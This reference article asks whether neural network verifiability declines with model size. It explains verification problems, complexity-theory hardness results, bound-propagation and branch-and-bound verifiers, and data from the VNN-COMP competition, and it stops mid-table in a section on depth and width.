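# Does verifiability of neural network behaviour decline with model size?

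## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves in a specified way on every input in a specified set. It extends formal verification, best known for checking hand-written programs, to functions learned through training. Software that searches for such proofs is called a verifier. Since 2020, the organisers of an annual competition, VNN-COMP, have run research groups' verifiers on shared problems.

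Many people assume that small networks can be proved safe and large ones cannot, and experts have made similar claims. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey of malicious logic hidden in a network's wiring and the ways to detect it, says that verifiers can certify small networks. Beyond roughly ten million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), it says, verifiers either run out of time or produce bounds too loose to be useful, which leaves modern image classifiers and all current language models "effectively unverifiable". The survey is not consistent about this threshold. Elsewhere it says verifiers give promising guarantees on networks of "tens of millions" of parameters and fail at the scale of transformers, the architecture behind language models.

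Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) write in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that verifiers "remain effective only for small, low-dimensional networks", so they split a robot's controller in two. A large pretrained model handles images and language, and a network with two layers of 32 neurons chooses the final action. They verify only the small network. "Low-dimensional" means that the network must also have few inputs, a condition missing from the ten-million figure.

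There is little dispute that verification is still limited for the largest models. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which sets out research priorities in AI safety, concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses verifiers to analyse networks' inner workings, acknowledges that these tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models but adds that they are scaling up rapidly. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) write in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that verifiers currently scale to "millions of parameters". These sources do not establish exactly where the limit lies or whether parameter count determines it.

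### What a network computes

A neural network is a function built from layers. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a layer by a matrix of weights A, a list of biases b and an activation function. The layer takes a list of numbers x, computes Ax + b, and applies the activation function to the result. Each number in the output belongs to one neuron, and the whole list becomes the input of the next layer. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters.

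The most important activation function for verification is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns z into max(z, 0). A ReLU neuron is "on" when z is positive and passes it through unchanged; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. If every neuron's state were known in advance, a ReLU network would reduce to a single linear formula. Verification is difficult because neurons can switch on or off depending on the input.

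Bollig's first example has two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

The last two terms always combine to x₂, and the first adds the difference when x₁ is larger, so the network computes the larger of its inputs exactly. Anyone can check this by hand. A second network in the notes has the same shape and less convenient weights:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

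It outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. This looks like an approximate maximum, but Bollig remarks that it is less clear what the network computes. Both networks have 13 parameters, so even at this size the parameter count does not determine how easy a network is to understand.

### Proofs, tests and verifiers

Suppose the second network must never output more than 10.1 when both inputs are between 0 and 10. Three corners of the square of allowed inputs meet this requirement: the output is 0.07 at (0, 0), 10.04 at (0, 10) and 9.99 at (10, 10). The fourth corner, (10, 0), violates it with an output of 10.85. Each test checks only one point, so testing cannot cover the infinitely many points in the square.

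Now let both inputs lie between 4 and 6, and set the output limit at 6.1. On this smaller square the first two neurons are always on. Only the third can switch, so there are two cases. When it is off, the output equals −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07, which is at most 6.034. When it is on, the output equals 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07, which is at most 6.029. Together, these bounds prove that the output stays below 6.1 at every point in the square.

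Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the general form of the problem. Given a network f, a set X of admissible inputs and a property ψ of the output, decide whether

for all x ∈ X, ψ(f(x)).

In practice, a verifier looks for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. If it can show that none exists, the property is proved. People choose both X and ψ, so "proved safe" means only that the network has been proved to satisfy ψ for every input in X. The proof does not cover inputs outside X or show that ψ was the right property to check.

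Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that a classifier's answer stays the same for all inputs within a set distance ε, the perturbation radius, of a given input x₀. For images, this usually means that every pixel value can change by up to ε at once. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 lets each value move by one step of an 8-bit image, which is too little to notice. A classifier scores each class and picks the highest. Troxell and colleagues express robustness through the margin at an input x, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The network is robust at x₀ exactly when the smallest margin within the radius is above zero.

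A certificate guarantees that a property such as this one holds at a given input. Some certificates rest on a proof, and others hold only with a stated probability. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which records the views of researchers convened by the US National Science Foundation, notes that probabilistic certificates are more feasible for complex systems but can miss rare events.

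A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier may also return "unknown", typically because it computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs (bound propagation) that are too loose to show whether the property holds. A complete verifier can still reach its time limit without a result.

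Soundness is the more basic requirement, and not every tool meets it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an entrant, SobolBox, that samples many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs it can reach, and reports that the property holds if those outputs stay within limits. Its developer calls these verdicts, which come from very thorough testing, high-confidence but unsound.

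### What "size" can mean

The ten-million figure counts parameters. That is the number people usually quote for a model, but a verifier may be sensitive to several other quantities:

- the number of neurons;
- depth, the number of layers;
- width, the number of neurons in a layer;
- effective input dimension, the number of input values that can vary in the problem at hand;
- the number of unstable neurons, meaning ReLU neurons that may be on or off within the input set, so that the verifier may have to consider both cases.

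Even the first three can vary separately from the parameter count. Two fully connected layers of equal width have one weight between them for every pair of neurons, so doubling a network's width roughly quadruples its weights, while doubling its depth only doubles them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin work with a network that has only one hidden layer but more than a billion weights, because it connects 4,096 inputs to 262,144 hidden neurons. Convolutional networks, common in image processing, can have many neurons with a modest parameter count because the neurons share weights.

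Input dimension comes apart from parameters more sharply still. The competition's benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues list them, include these:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Input values that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Image classification with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| TLL Verify Bench | Synthetic test functions | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
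| cGAN | Generating images of a vehicle at a set distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values |

The TLL networks are the clearest case. The largest has 67 million parameters but only two inputs, each between −2 and 2, so its behaviour on that set can be plotted as a surface over a square. A verifier can cut the square into four by halving each side, and cut again where it needs more detail. For a network with 3,072 inputs, halving the range of each would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces. The parameter count also overstates the effective size of the TLL networks. Many of their weights are zero because their designer stacked separate computations into one fully connected network so that more verifiers could read it.

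The VGGNet16 row shows that effective input dimension depends on the property being verified as well as on the network. Every problem uses the same 138 million parameters, but the problems differ in how much of the image may vary. The theoretical paper *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) accordingly treats the effect of input dimension separately from the effect of adding neurons at a fixed input dimension.

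The number of unstable neurons also depends on the range of inputs being checked. With the same weights, two of the three neurons in the small network above can switch when the inputs range from 0 to 10, but only one can when they range from 4 to 6. The number also depends on how the function is written as a network. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool, Relusplitter, that makes a property harder to prove by converting a network into one that has more unstable neurons but gives the same output for every input.

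Troxell and colleagues, by contrast, construct a network that can be arbitrarily large and still, in principle, easy to verify. For each input value x, the first part of the network computes t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β), where the interval from α to β contains every value that x may take. Both ReLU terms are therefore always zero, so the rest of the network receives the same input t whatever x is. The network can have a billion parameters and no unstable neurons, and running it once settles whether the property holds. Nobody would deploy such a network, and experiments would be needed to show whether a given verifier exploits the shortcut, but the construction shows that parameter count alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify.

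### Three measures of verifiability

"Verifiable" is as ambiguous as "large". Three measures need to be kept apart.

A verifier needs time and memory for each proof. Each instance in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier that exceeds the limit scores nothing for that instance. A verifier can also run out of memory before it runs out of time. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's network with one hidden layer, the first weight matrix alone takes up about 4 gigabytes, and the verifier needs more memory for its own calculations.

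Certified accuracy measures how often a verifier can give a certificate. For classifiers, the standard version is certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at radius ε. If a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly and a verifier certifies 50 of those, the certified robust accuracy is 50%. Some of the other 30 correctly classified images may have real counterexamples nearby, so no verifier could certify them, while others may have a proof that the verifier could not find. The measure therefore reflects the network's training as well as the verifier's strength, and a tiny network that takes little compute to analyse can still score badly because it is fragile.

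Property coverage is the share of the properties people care about that they can state formally. Bollig gives the example of an animal classifier, which is correct if it recognises dogs as dogs, but nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog. Robustness can be stated formally, and so can some forms of fairness, such as a loan decision that does not change when only the applicant's gender does. According to the NSF workshop report, formal verification often cannot deal with semantic properties because they have no analytical form. The report lists this obstacle separately from "serious scalability challenges". Corsi and colleagues get round this obstacle by choosing requirements, such as avoiding collisions, that they can express through distance sensors and the robot's position.

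Whether verifiability declines with size may depend on the measure. Childress and colleagues' claim about time-outs concerns the computation a proof takes, while their claim about loose limits concerns certificates that a verifier fails to produce. A larger network might well need more computation per proof and still be certified at more inputs, if the extra capacity let it learn a more robust function. Property coverage has no direct link to size, since changing the number of neurons does not make it easier to define what counts as a dog. Coverage may still fall as models grow, because people tend to give large models the tasks whose correct performance is hardest to define.

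## What complexity theory says about size

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, taking the worst case at each size. Its best-known result about ReLU networks is that verifying them is NP-complete. The theorems are narrower than a general claim that proofs become infeasible as networks grow. They concern the number of ReLU neurons, the number of inputs and the depth, and some of the hard networks they describe are very small.

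### NP-completeness

A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Every problem in NP translates into each of them, so a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula like this one true:

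(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄)

Each bracket is a clause, and n variables can be set in 2ⁿ ways. Nobody knows whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm. This is the P versus NP problem. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow ranks it as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who built an early verifier called Reluplex, argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, agreed with the theorem but found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

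One half of the NP-completeness proof is showing that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it. But a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and they didn't explain why it should be short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are on and which are off. With those states fixed, the network is linear, so finding an input that breaks the property becomes a linear program, which is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time.

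The same argument gives a simple algorithm. If k ReLU neurons can each be on or off, there are at most 2ᵏ on/off patterns, and a verifier can solve one linear program for each. Sälzer and Lange conclude that verification takes only polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLU neurons. A neuron that cannot switch within the input set acts as a linear function there, so k only needs to count the neurons that can switch, which are called unstable. Ten unstable neurons require at most 1,024 linear programs, whether the network has a hundred parameters or a billion, while three hundred require up to 2 × 10⁹⁰.

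The search for a counterexample is NP-complete, while proving that none exists is coNP-complete. A counterexample is a single input that anyone can check by running it through the network. Nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short for true properties, and most theorists expect that there is none. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that a complete verifier has to use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and can take exponential time, while an incomplete verifier stays fast by not guaranteeing an answer.

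### A formula written as a network

The other half of the proof translates 3-SAT into verification. Sälzer and Lange manage this with a single hidden layer. For the formula above, the network takes four inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

y = [ReLU(½ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − ½)] + … + [ReLU(½ − x₄) + ReLU(x₄ − ½)]
 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

Each square bracket equals the distance of one input from ½. That distance reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1, so the first line adds up to 2 only if every input is 0 (false) or 1 (true). Each neuron in the second line stands for a clause. When every input is 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 0 if its clause is true and 1 if it is false. For example, the inputs (1, 1, 1, 0) make every clause true and give y = 2, while (0, 1, 0, 0) make the third clause false and give y = 1.

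The output therefore reaches 2 exactly when the formula has a solution, so any complete verifier that decides whether y stays below 2 also solves the 3-SAT problem. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with n inputs and 2n + m hidden neurons. The example has 11 neurons and 67 parameters. A formula with 200 variables and 800 clauses gives 1,200 neurons and about 242,000 parameters. Although that is a small fraction of the ten million parameters at which Childress and colleagues put the limit of verification, the network encodes a search through 2²⁰⁰ assignments.

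The weights and biases here are only −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, which training is unlikely to produce. Sälzer and Lange address this objection by proving that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, any one negative number and any one positive number.

The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP is built on this idea. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes how to generate such networks from arbitrary logical formulas with clauses of any length. The construction forces each input to be 0 or 1 with a slightly different condition, x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which has no other solutions. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden neurons.

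These problems are useful for catching unsound verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers generally do not know the right answer to an instance in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. With SAT ReLU, however, an ordinary SAT solver can settle the original formula independently. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10.

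### Inputs and depth

Counting 2ᴺ patterns for N neurons usually overstates the work, because most patterns never occur. Take a network with two inputs and one hidden layer. Each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and N lines cut a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 pieces. With d inputs, the limit is

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of N. For 100 neurons this gives:

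| Inputs | Largest possible number of pieces |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 5 | 79,375,496 |
| 10 | about 19 trillion |
| 100 or more | 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

With two inputs, doubling the layer from 100 to 200 neurons raises the limit only to 20,101. Keeping 100 neurons but going from two inputs to five multiplies the limit by more than 15,000.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends the count to deeper networks and turns it into an algorithm. The algorithm starts with the whole input space as one region and works through the network layer by layer. Inside a region, every earlier neuron has a fixed state, so each neuron in the next layer switches along a flat boundary. These boundaries cut the region into at most about nᵈ smaller ones, where n is the width, so after h hidden layers there are at most about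 n^(hd) regions. Linear programs then check the property on each region.

This method runs in polynomial time when the number of inputs and layers is fixed, so a network as wide as the largest TLL benchmark, which has 67 million parameters but only two inputs, may still be verifiable. The polynomial can still be very large. A network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons has about 13,000 parameters, as many as the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Its bound is 50³⁰, or roughly 10⁵¹ regions, and doubling its width would multiply that bound by about a billion. These are upper limits, and a given network may have far fewer regions.

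Verification probably has no algorithm that keeps d out of the exponent of n. Theorists call problems that have such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable. With ten inputs and a width of 1,000, an algorithm that took time proportional to 2ᵈ·n³ would need about 10¹² steps, whereas nᵈ is 10³⁰. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs with one hidden layer, and W[h]-hard with h hidden layers. The W classes form a hierarchy, and each added layer moves verification up one level. Theorists believe that problems hard for any of these classes are not fixed-parameter tractable.

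Froese and colleagues start their proof from the problem of deciding whether a graph with nodes in k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all linked to each other. They build a ReLU network with only k inputs and one hidden layer, in which the value of each input represents the choice of a node. They number the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum of two inputs identifies a possible link. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the linked group exists, and at least 1 lower if it does not. A fast verifier for networks with few inputs could therefore quickly find small linked groups in large graphs, which nobody knows how to do.

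Approximate answers can also be hard to compute. Froese and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to estimate a network's maximum output to within any constant factor. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change, so it can support a robustness certificate. Computing it is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and approximating it is NP-hard for networks with two or more. But for input-convex networks, whose weights force the output to be a convex function of the input, one version of the Lipschitz constant takes only polynomial time to compute.

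Verification can be hard even for networks with few inputs if their depth can grow. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons in each layer. With one neuron per layer it takes polynomial time, and the cases of two and three remain open. Each layer of width four has 20 parameters, so a network with 500 layers has about 10,000.

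The construction encodes a truth assignment as one number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. True, false, true becomes 0.131, which is 29/64. The network extracts one digit at a time and tests the clauses as it goes. Because an input can be any number between 0 and 1, the network also needs a part that outputs zero only very close to the 2ⁿ valid codes. Bournez and colleagues build this part by applying the same small piece of network n times, which produces a fractal pattern.

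This result depends on exact arithmetic. A formula with 100 variables needs an input with about 200 binary digits. An ordinary 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all on a network this small. The single-layer translation of 3-SAT depends less on exact arithmetic because it spreads the assignment over many inputs.

### Quantized, recurrent and transformer networks

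Quantized networks store their numbers at low precision to save memory and energy. Sälzer and Lange's three-value theorem shows that verification remains hard with low-precision weights. It also remains hard with low-precision inputs and neuron outputs. In the 3-SAT network above, every value is a multiple of ½ if the inputs are, so the translation still works on hardware that can represent nothing finer.

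A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly to its own output. If the number of repetitions is fixed, it unrolls into an ordinary deep network and the results above apply. If there is no limit, verification is harder than NP-complete. Bournez and colleagues recall an earlier theorem that a ReLU network of width three can carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so repeating the network runs the machine. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will eventually halt, so no verifier can decide every question about what a recurrent network with exact arithmetic will eventually do.

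Transformers alternate attention, which mixes information between positions in the input, with small fully connected networks. Setting the attention weights to zero leaves the fully connected part. A transformer that uses ReLU there and has no normalisation layers can contain the 3-SAT network, so verification is NP-hard. The argument that ReLU verification is in NP does not carry over, because attention multiplies values that depend on the input, so fixing the state of every neuron no longer leaves a linear program. Many transformers also use a smooth activation such as GELU instead of ReLU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe verification with smooth activations as at least as hard as with ReLU, and its exact complexity class as unsettled.

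### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not determine how slow the best algorithm must be. Even if P and NP differ, 3-SAT might take much less than exponential time. To get firmer bounds, theorists have often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables.

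The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time, as Fortnow sets out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a polynomial multiplied by

2^O(n · log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, which contradicts the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently reached the same conclusion, using a core algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input. Both companies provided proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

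The results about verification fare differently, depending on what they assumed:

| Result | Assumed the hypothesis? | Status now |
|---|---|---|
| Verification is NP-complete, even with one hidden layer | No | Stands |
| Verification is NP-complete with one input and width four | No | Stands |
| Verification is W[h]-hard in the number of inputs | No | Stands |
| No algorithm can do much better than listing all n^(hd) regions | Yes | Unsupported, though it may still be true |

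The last row is Froese and colleagues' claim that listing the regions is "essentially optimal" under the hypothesis. It was the strongest statement available about how input dimension and depth affect the computation a proof requires. As Computational Complexity points out, the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. Someone may yet prove the bound another way, or find a faster algorithm.

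Refuting the hypothesis does not affect the theorem that verification is W[1]-hard, which rests on a translation between problems. The hypothesis implied that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, so theorists have lost one reason for believing this, but the refutation does not show that these problems are fixed-parameter tractable.

The argument for another bound, based directly on the 3-SAT network, also no longer works. Because the formula's n variables become the network's n inputs, the hypothesis implied that no verifier could handle every network with one hidden layer in time 2^o(n). For networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, a program could even read the formula back from the weights and run the new algorithm on it.

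It would gain nothing by doing so. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the new exponent equals n at 65,536 variables and falls to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶. The real algorithm is much worse. Szeider worked through its parameter choices in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it is just exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical SAT solvers, which records each dead end to avoid repeating it. NeuralSAT, one of the competing verifiers, already applies that method to combinations of neuron states.

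The algorithm also does not speed up NP problems in general. According to Computational Complexity, it offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. Translating general ReLU networks would likely create the same difficulty, since the formula would need many variables to represent the arithmetic on each weight.

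### Worst cases and trained networks

A hardness theorem about a class of networks guarantees only that some networks in the class are hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange correctly observe that practical networks easily meet the conditions for NP-hardness. Almost any trained network has a hidden layer and both positive and negative weights. No polynomial-time verifier can therefore settle every property of every such network unless P equals NP, but a particular trained network need not be one of the hard ones. The networks in SAT ReLU were constructed from formulas rather than trained.

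SAT is NP-complete, yet solvers often handle large practical formulas quickly. Other formulas still take them exponential time. The theorems describe how the difficulty of verification grows with network size. They don't establish how hard any particular network is to verify, or a threshold, such as ten million parameters, at which verification becomes infeasible.

The number of inputs in the theorems also does not reflect the structure of real data. A standard robustness property lets every pixel vary independently, including in directions that no camera would produce, so the effective input dimension stays high however simple the data. This weakens a reason Froese and colleagues give for studying networks with few inputs, namely the common assumption that realistic images lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the number of pixels.

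Training can change how many neurons are unstable within the input set, and how many of their on/off patterns occur there. A large network with a few dozen unstable neurons near a given image may be easier to verify at that image than a small one with several hundred. The theorems do not predict these counts from the number of parameters, so researchers have to measure them on trained networks.

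## How a verifier builds a proof, and where size adds cost

Most current verifiers combine bound propagation with branch and bound. They compute limits on the network's outputs and split the problem into cases only when those limits are too loose to settle it. The time and memory needed to compute one set of limits grow polynomially with the size of the network. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, which is not directly determined by the number of parameters.

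A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show each step:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The property to prove is f(x) ≤ 1. Because the output reaches 1, a verifier can prove this only if the upper limit it computes is exact. The formulas below follow Vorobyov and Ilyushin, who describe the methods used in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Ladner and colleagues list in first place at VNN-COMP 2026.

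### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation gives every neuron a lowest and a highest possible value, and carries these intervals through the network one layer at a time. For a layer y = Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u, the new limits are

lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

W⁺ contains the positive weights, with zeros elsewhere, and W⁻ contains the negative ones. ReLU then turns any negative limit into zero.

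In the example, the first neuron outputs between 0 and 2. The second receives x − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, so it outputs between 0 and 1. The upper limit on f is therefore 2 − 0 = 2, which does not prove the property. The calculation treats the two neurons' ranges as independent, even though both neurons depend on the same input. It therefore combines ReLU(x) = 2, which happens only at x = 2, with ReLU(x − 1) = 0, which happens only when x is at most 1.

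This error can compound from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin take two inputs between −1 and 1 and compute their sum and difference. Adding those two results gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4. Each further pair of such layers doubles the overestimate, so after 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. In general, widths can grow like ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix with its minus signs removed, which is 2 in this example.

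### Linear bounds

CROWN keeps the connection to the input. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the neuron receives a value z between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin. Researchers call this kind of enclosure a relaxation. Stable neurons need none, because they equal either z or 0 throughout the input set.

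CROWN works backwards from the output, substituting these lines until the limit on the output is a linear function of the original inputs, Ax + b. The largest value of this function is easy to find because it occurs with each input at one end of its range.

The first neuron in the example is always on, so it equals x. The second has l = −1 and u = 1, and it enters with a minus sign, so the upper limit on f uses its lower line:

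f(x) ≤ x − λ(x − 1) = (1 − λ)x + λ

This is largest over the range from 0 to 2 at x = 2, where it equals 2 − λ. A slope of λ = 0 gives 2, which is no better than intervals, while a slope of λ = 1 gives exactly 1 and proves the property.

### Adjustable slopes

CROWN fixes its slopes in advance. α-CROWN makes the slope of each unstable neuron a variable, α, and adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the final limit. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid limit, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any point and remain sound. In the example, the limit is 2 − α, so the adjustment raises α to 1, which completes the proof.

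Some properties are out of reach for any choice of slopes. Take the network from the start of this reference that computes the larger of two numbers, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Only the first neuron is unstable. It enters with a plus sign, so the upper limit uses its upper line, which has no adjustable slope:

max(x₁, x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2

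This reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the network never outputs more than 1.

### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the error. If x₁ is at least x₂, the first neuron is on and the network outputs x₁. Otherwise, the neuron is off and the network outputs x₂. In both cases the output is at most 1.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier picks an unstable neuron, creates one subproblem in which it is on and another in which it is off, and computes new limits for both. It splits any subproblem that remains undecided, which produces a tree of cases. The property holds if the limits are tight enough to prove it at the end of every branch, and the search stops if the verifier finds a counterexample anywhere in the tree.

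Each subproblem comes with a condition, such as x − 1 ≤ 0, that the verifier has to use. It could solve a linear program for every subproblem, but β-CROWN avoids that by adding the condition to the linear limit with a multiplier β. Suppose the verifier splits the second neuron of the worked example. When the neuron is on, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. When it is off, f(x) = x, and 1 − x cannot be negative, so

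f(x) ≤ x + β(1 − x)

for every β of zero or more. With β = 0 the largest value over the whole range is 2. With β = 1 it is 1, which proves this case too. The verifier adjusts β by gradient steps along with the slopes. Because the work consists of matrix multiplications, a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of subproblems at once. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also uses mixed integer programming, a general method for optimisation problems with yes-or-no choices, but only on smaller networks.

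### How many cases

In the worst case, the number of subproblems in branch and bound doubles with each unstable neuron, like the number of on/off patterns counted earlier. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which describes a method that α,β-CROWN adopted that year, gives a worst case on the order of 2ᵘ subproblems for u unstable ReLU neurons.

For example, suppose 20 copies of the maximum network are placed side by side, each with its own two inputs, and their outputs are added together. The verifier has to prove that the total is at most 20. Each copy adds 1.5 to the upper limit until the verifier splits its unstable neuron, and 1 afterwards. The limit reaches 20 only once the verifier has split all 20 neurons, so the tree ends in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases. The whole network has 60 neurons and 2,521 parameters. Bounding each copy separately would have taken 40 cases.

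The number of cases needed depends on how close the property is to failing. If the total only had to be at most 25, the verifier could leave ten copies unsplit, and 1,024 cases would be enough.

Fixing one neuron as on or off can also fix others. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a method that detects neurons that are unstable over the full input set but stable within a branch. For example, if a network contains both ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − ½), the second neuron is always on in the branch where x is at least 1.

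Older measurements on trained networks already separated total size from instability. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports these averages for classifiers of handwritten digits, at a perturbation radius of 0.1:

| Network | ReLU neurons | Possibly unstable | Seconds per proof attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
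| Small convolutional, one training method | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, another training method | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Fully connected, 500 neurons | 500 | 298 | 312 |
| Fully connected, 400 neurons | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |

The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, yet one took almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The largest network was faster to verify than a network with about a hundredth of its neurons. The number of unstable neurons does not fully explain these differences, since the largest network and that smaller one have about 300 each. But before the main search, the verifier could rule out on average about seven of the nine wrong digits for the largest network and none for the smaller one.

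The number of unstable neurons also depends on the input set. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) lists an average of 17 unstable neurons out of 2,068 under one setting of its verification problem and 406 under another. Training also affects the number. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports a network that kept over half of its neurons stable at a radius where rival training methods kept almost none stable.

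Troxell and colleagues found that even a large share of unstable neurons had little effect on time-outs when the classifier's margin depended on only a few inputs. To measure how many inputs the margin depended on, they took its gradient with respect to the inputs and divided the squared sum of the gradient's absolute values by the sum of its squares. The result is 1 if a single input matters and r if r inputs matter equally. In one set of image classifiers, seven problems scored above 1,000, and at most two of the five verifiers could prove each of them.

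The same study tested the arbitrarily large networks described earlier, whose first part outputs a constant. Four verifiers proved all five instances in under six seconds on average. The fifth verifier did not support the networks' format.

### Depth and width

Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran an experiment that isolates what interval bounds lose in deeper networks. To divide the work between two GPUs, they replaced CROWN's linear bounds with interval bounds for some of the neurons inside a network. They then compared the output limits with those from ordinary CROWN, on digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer and a radius of 0.02:

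| Layers | Largest change in a lower limit | Largest change in an upper limit |
|---|---|---|
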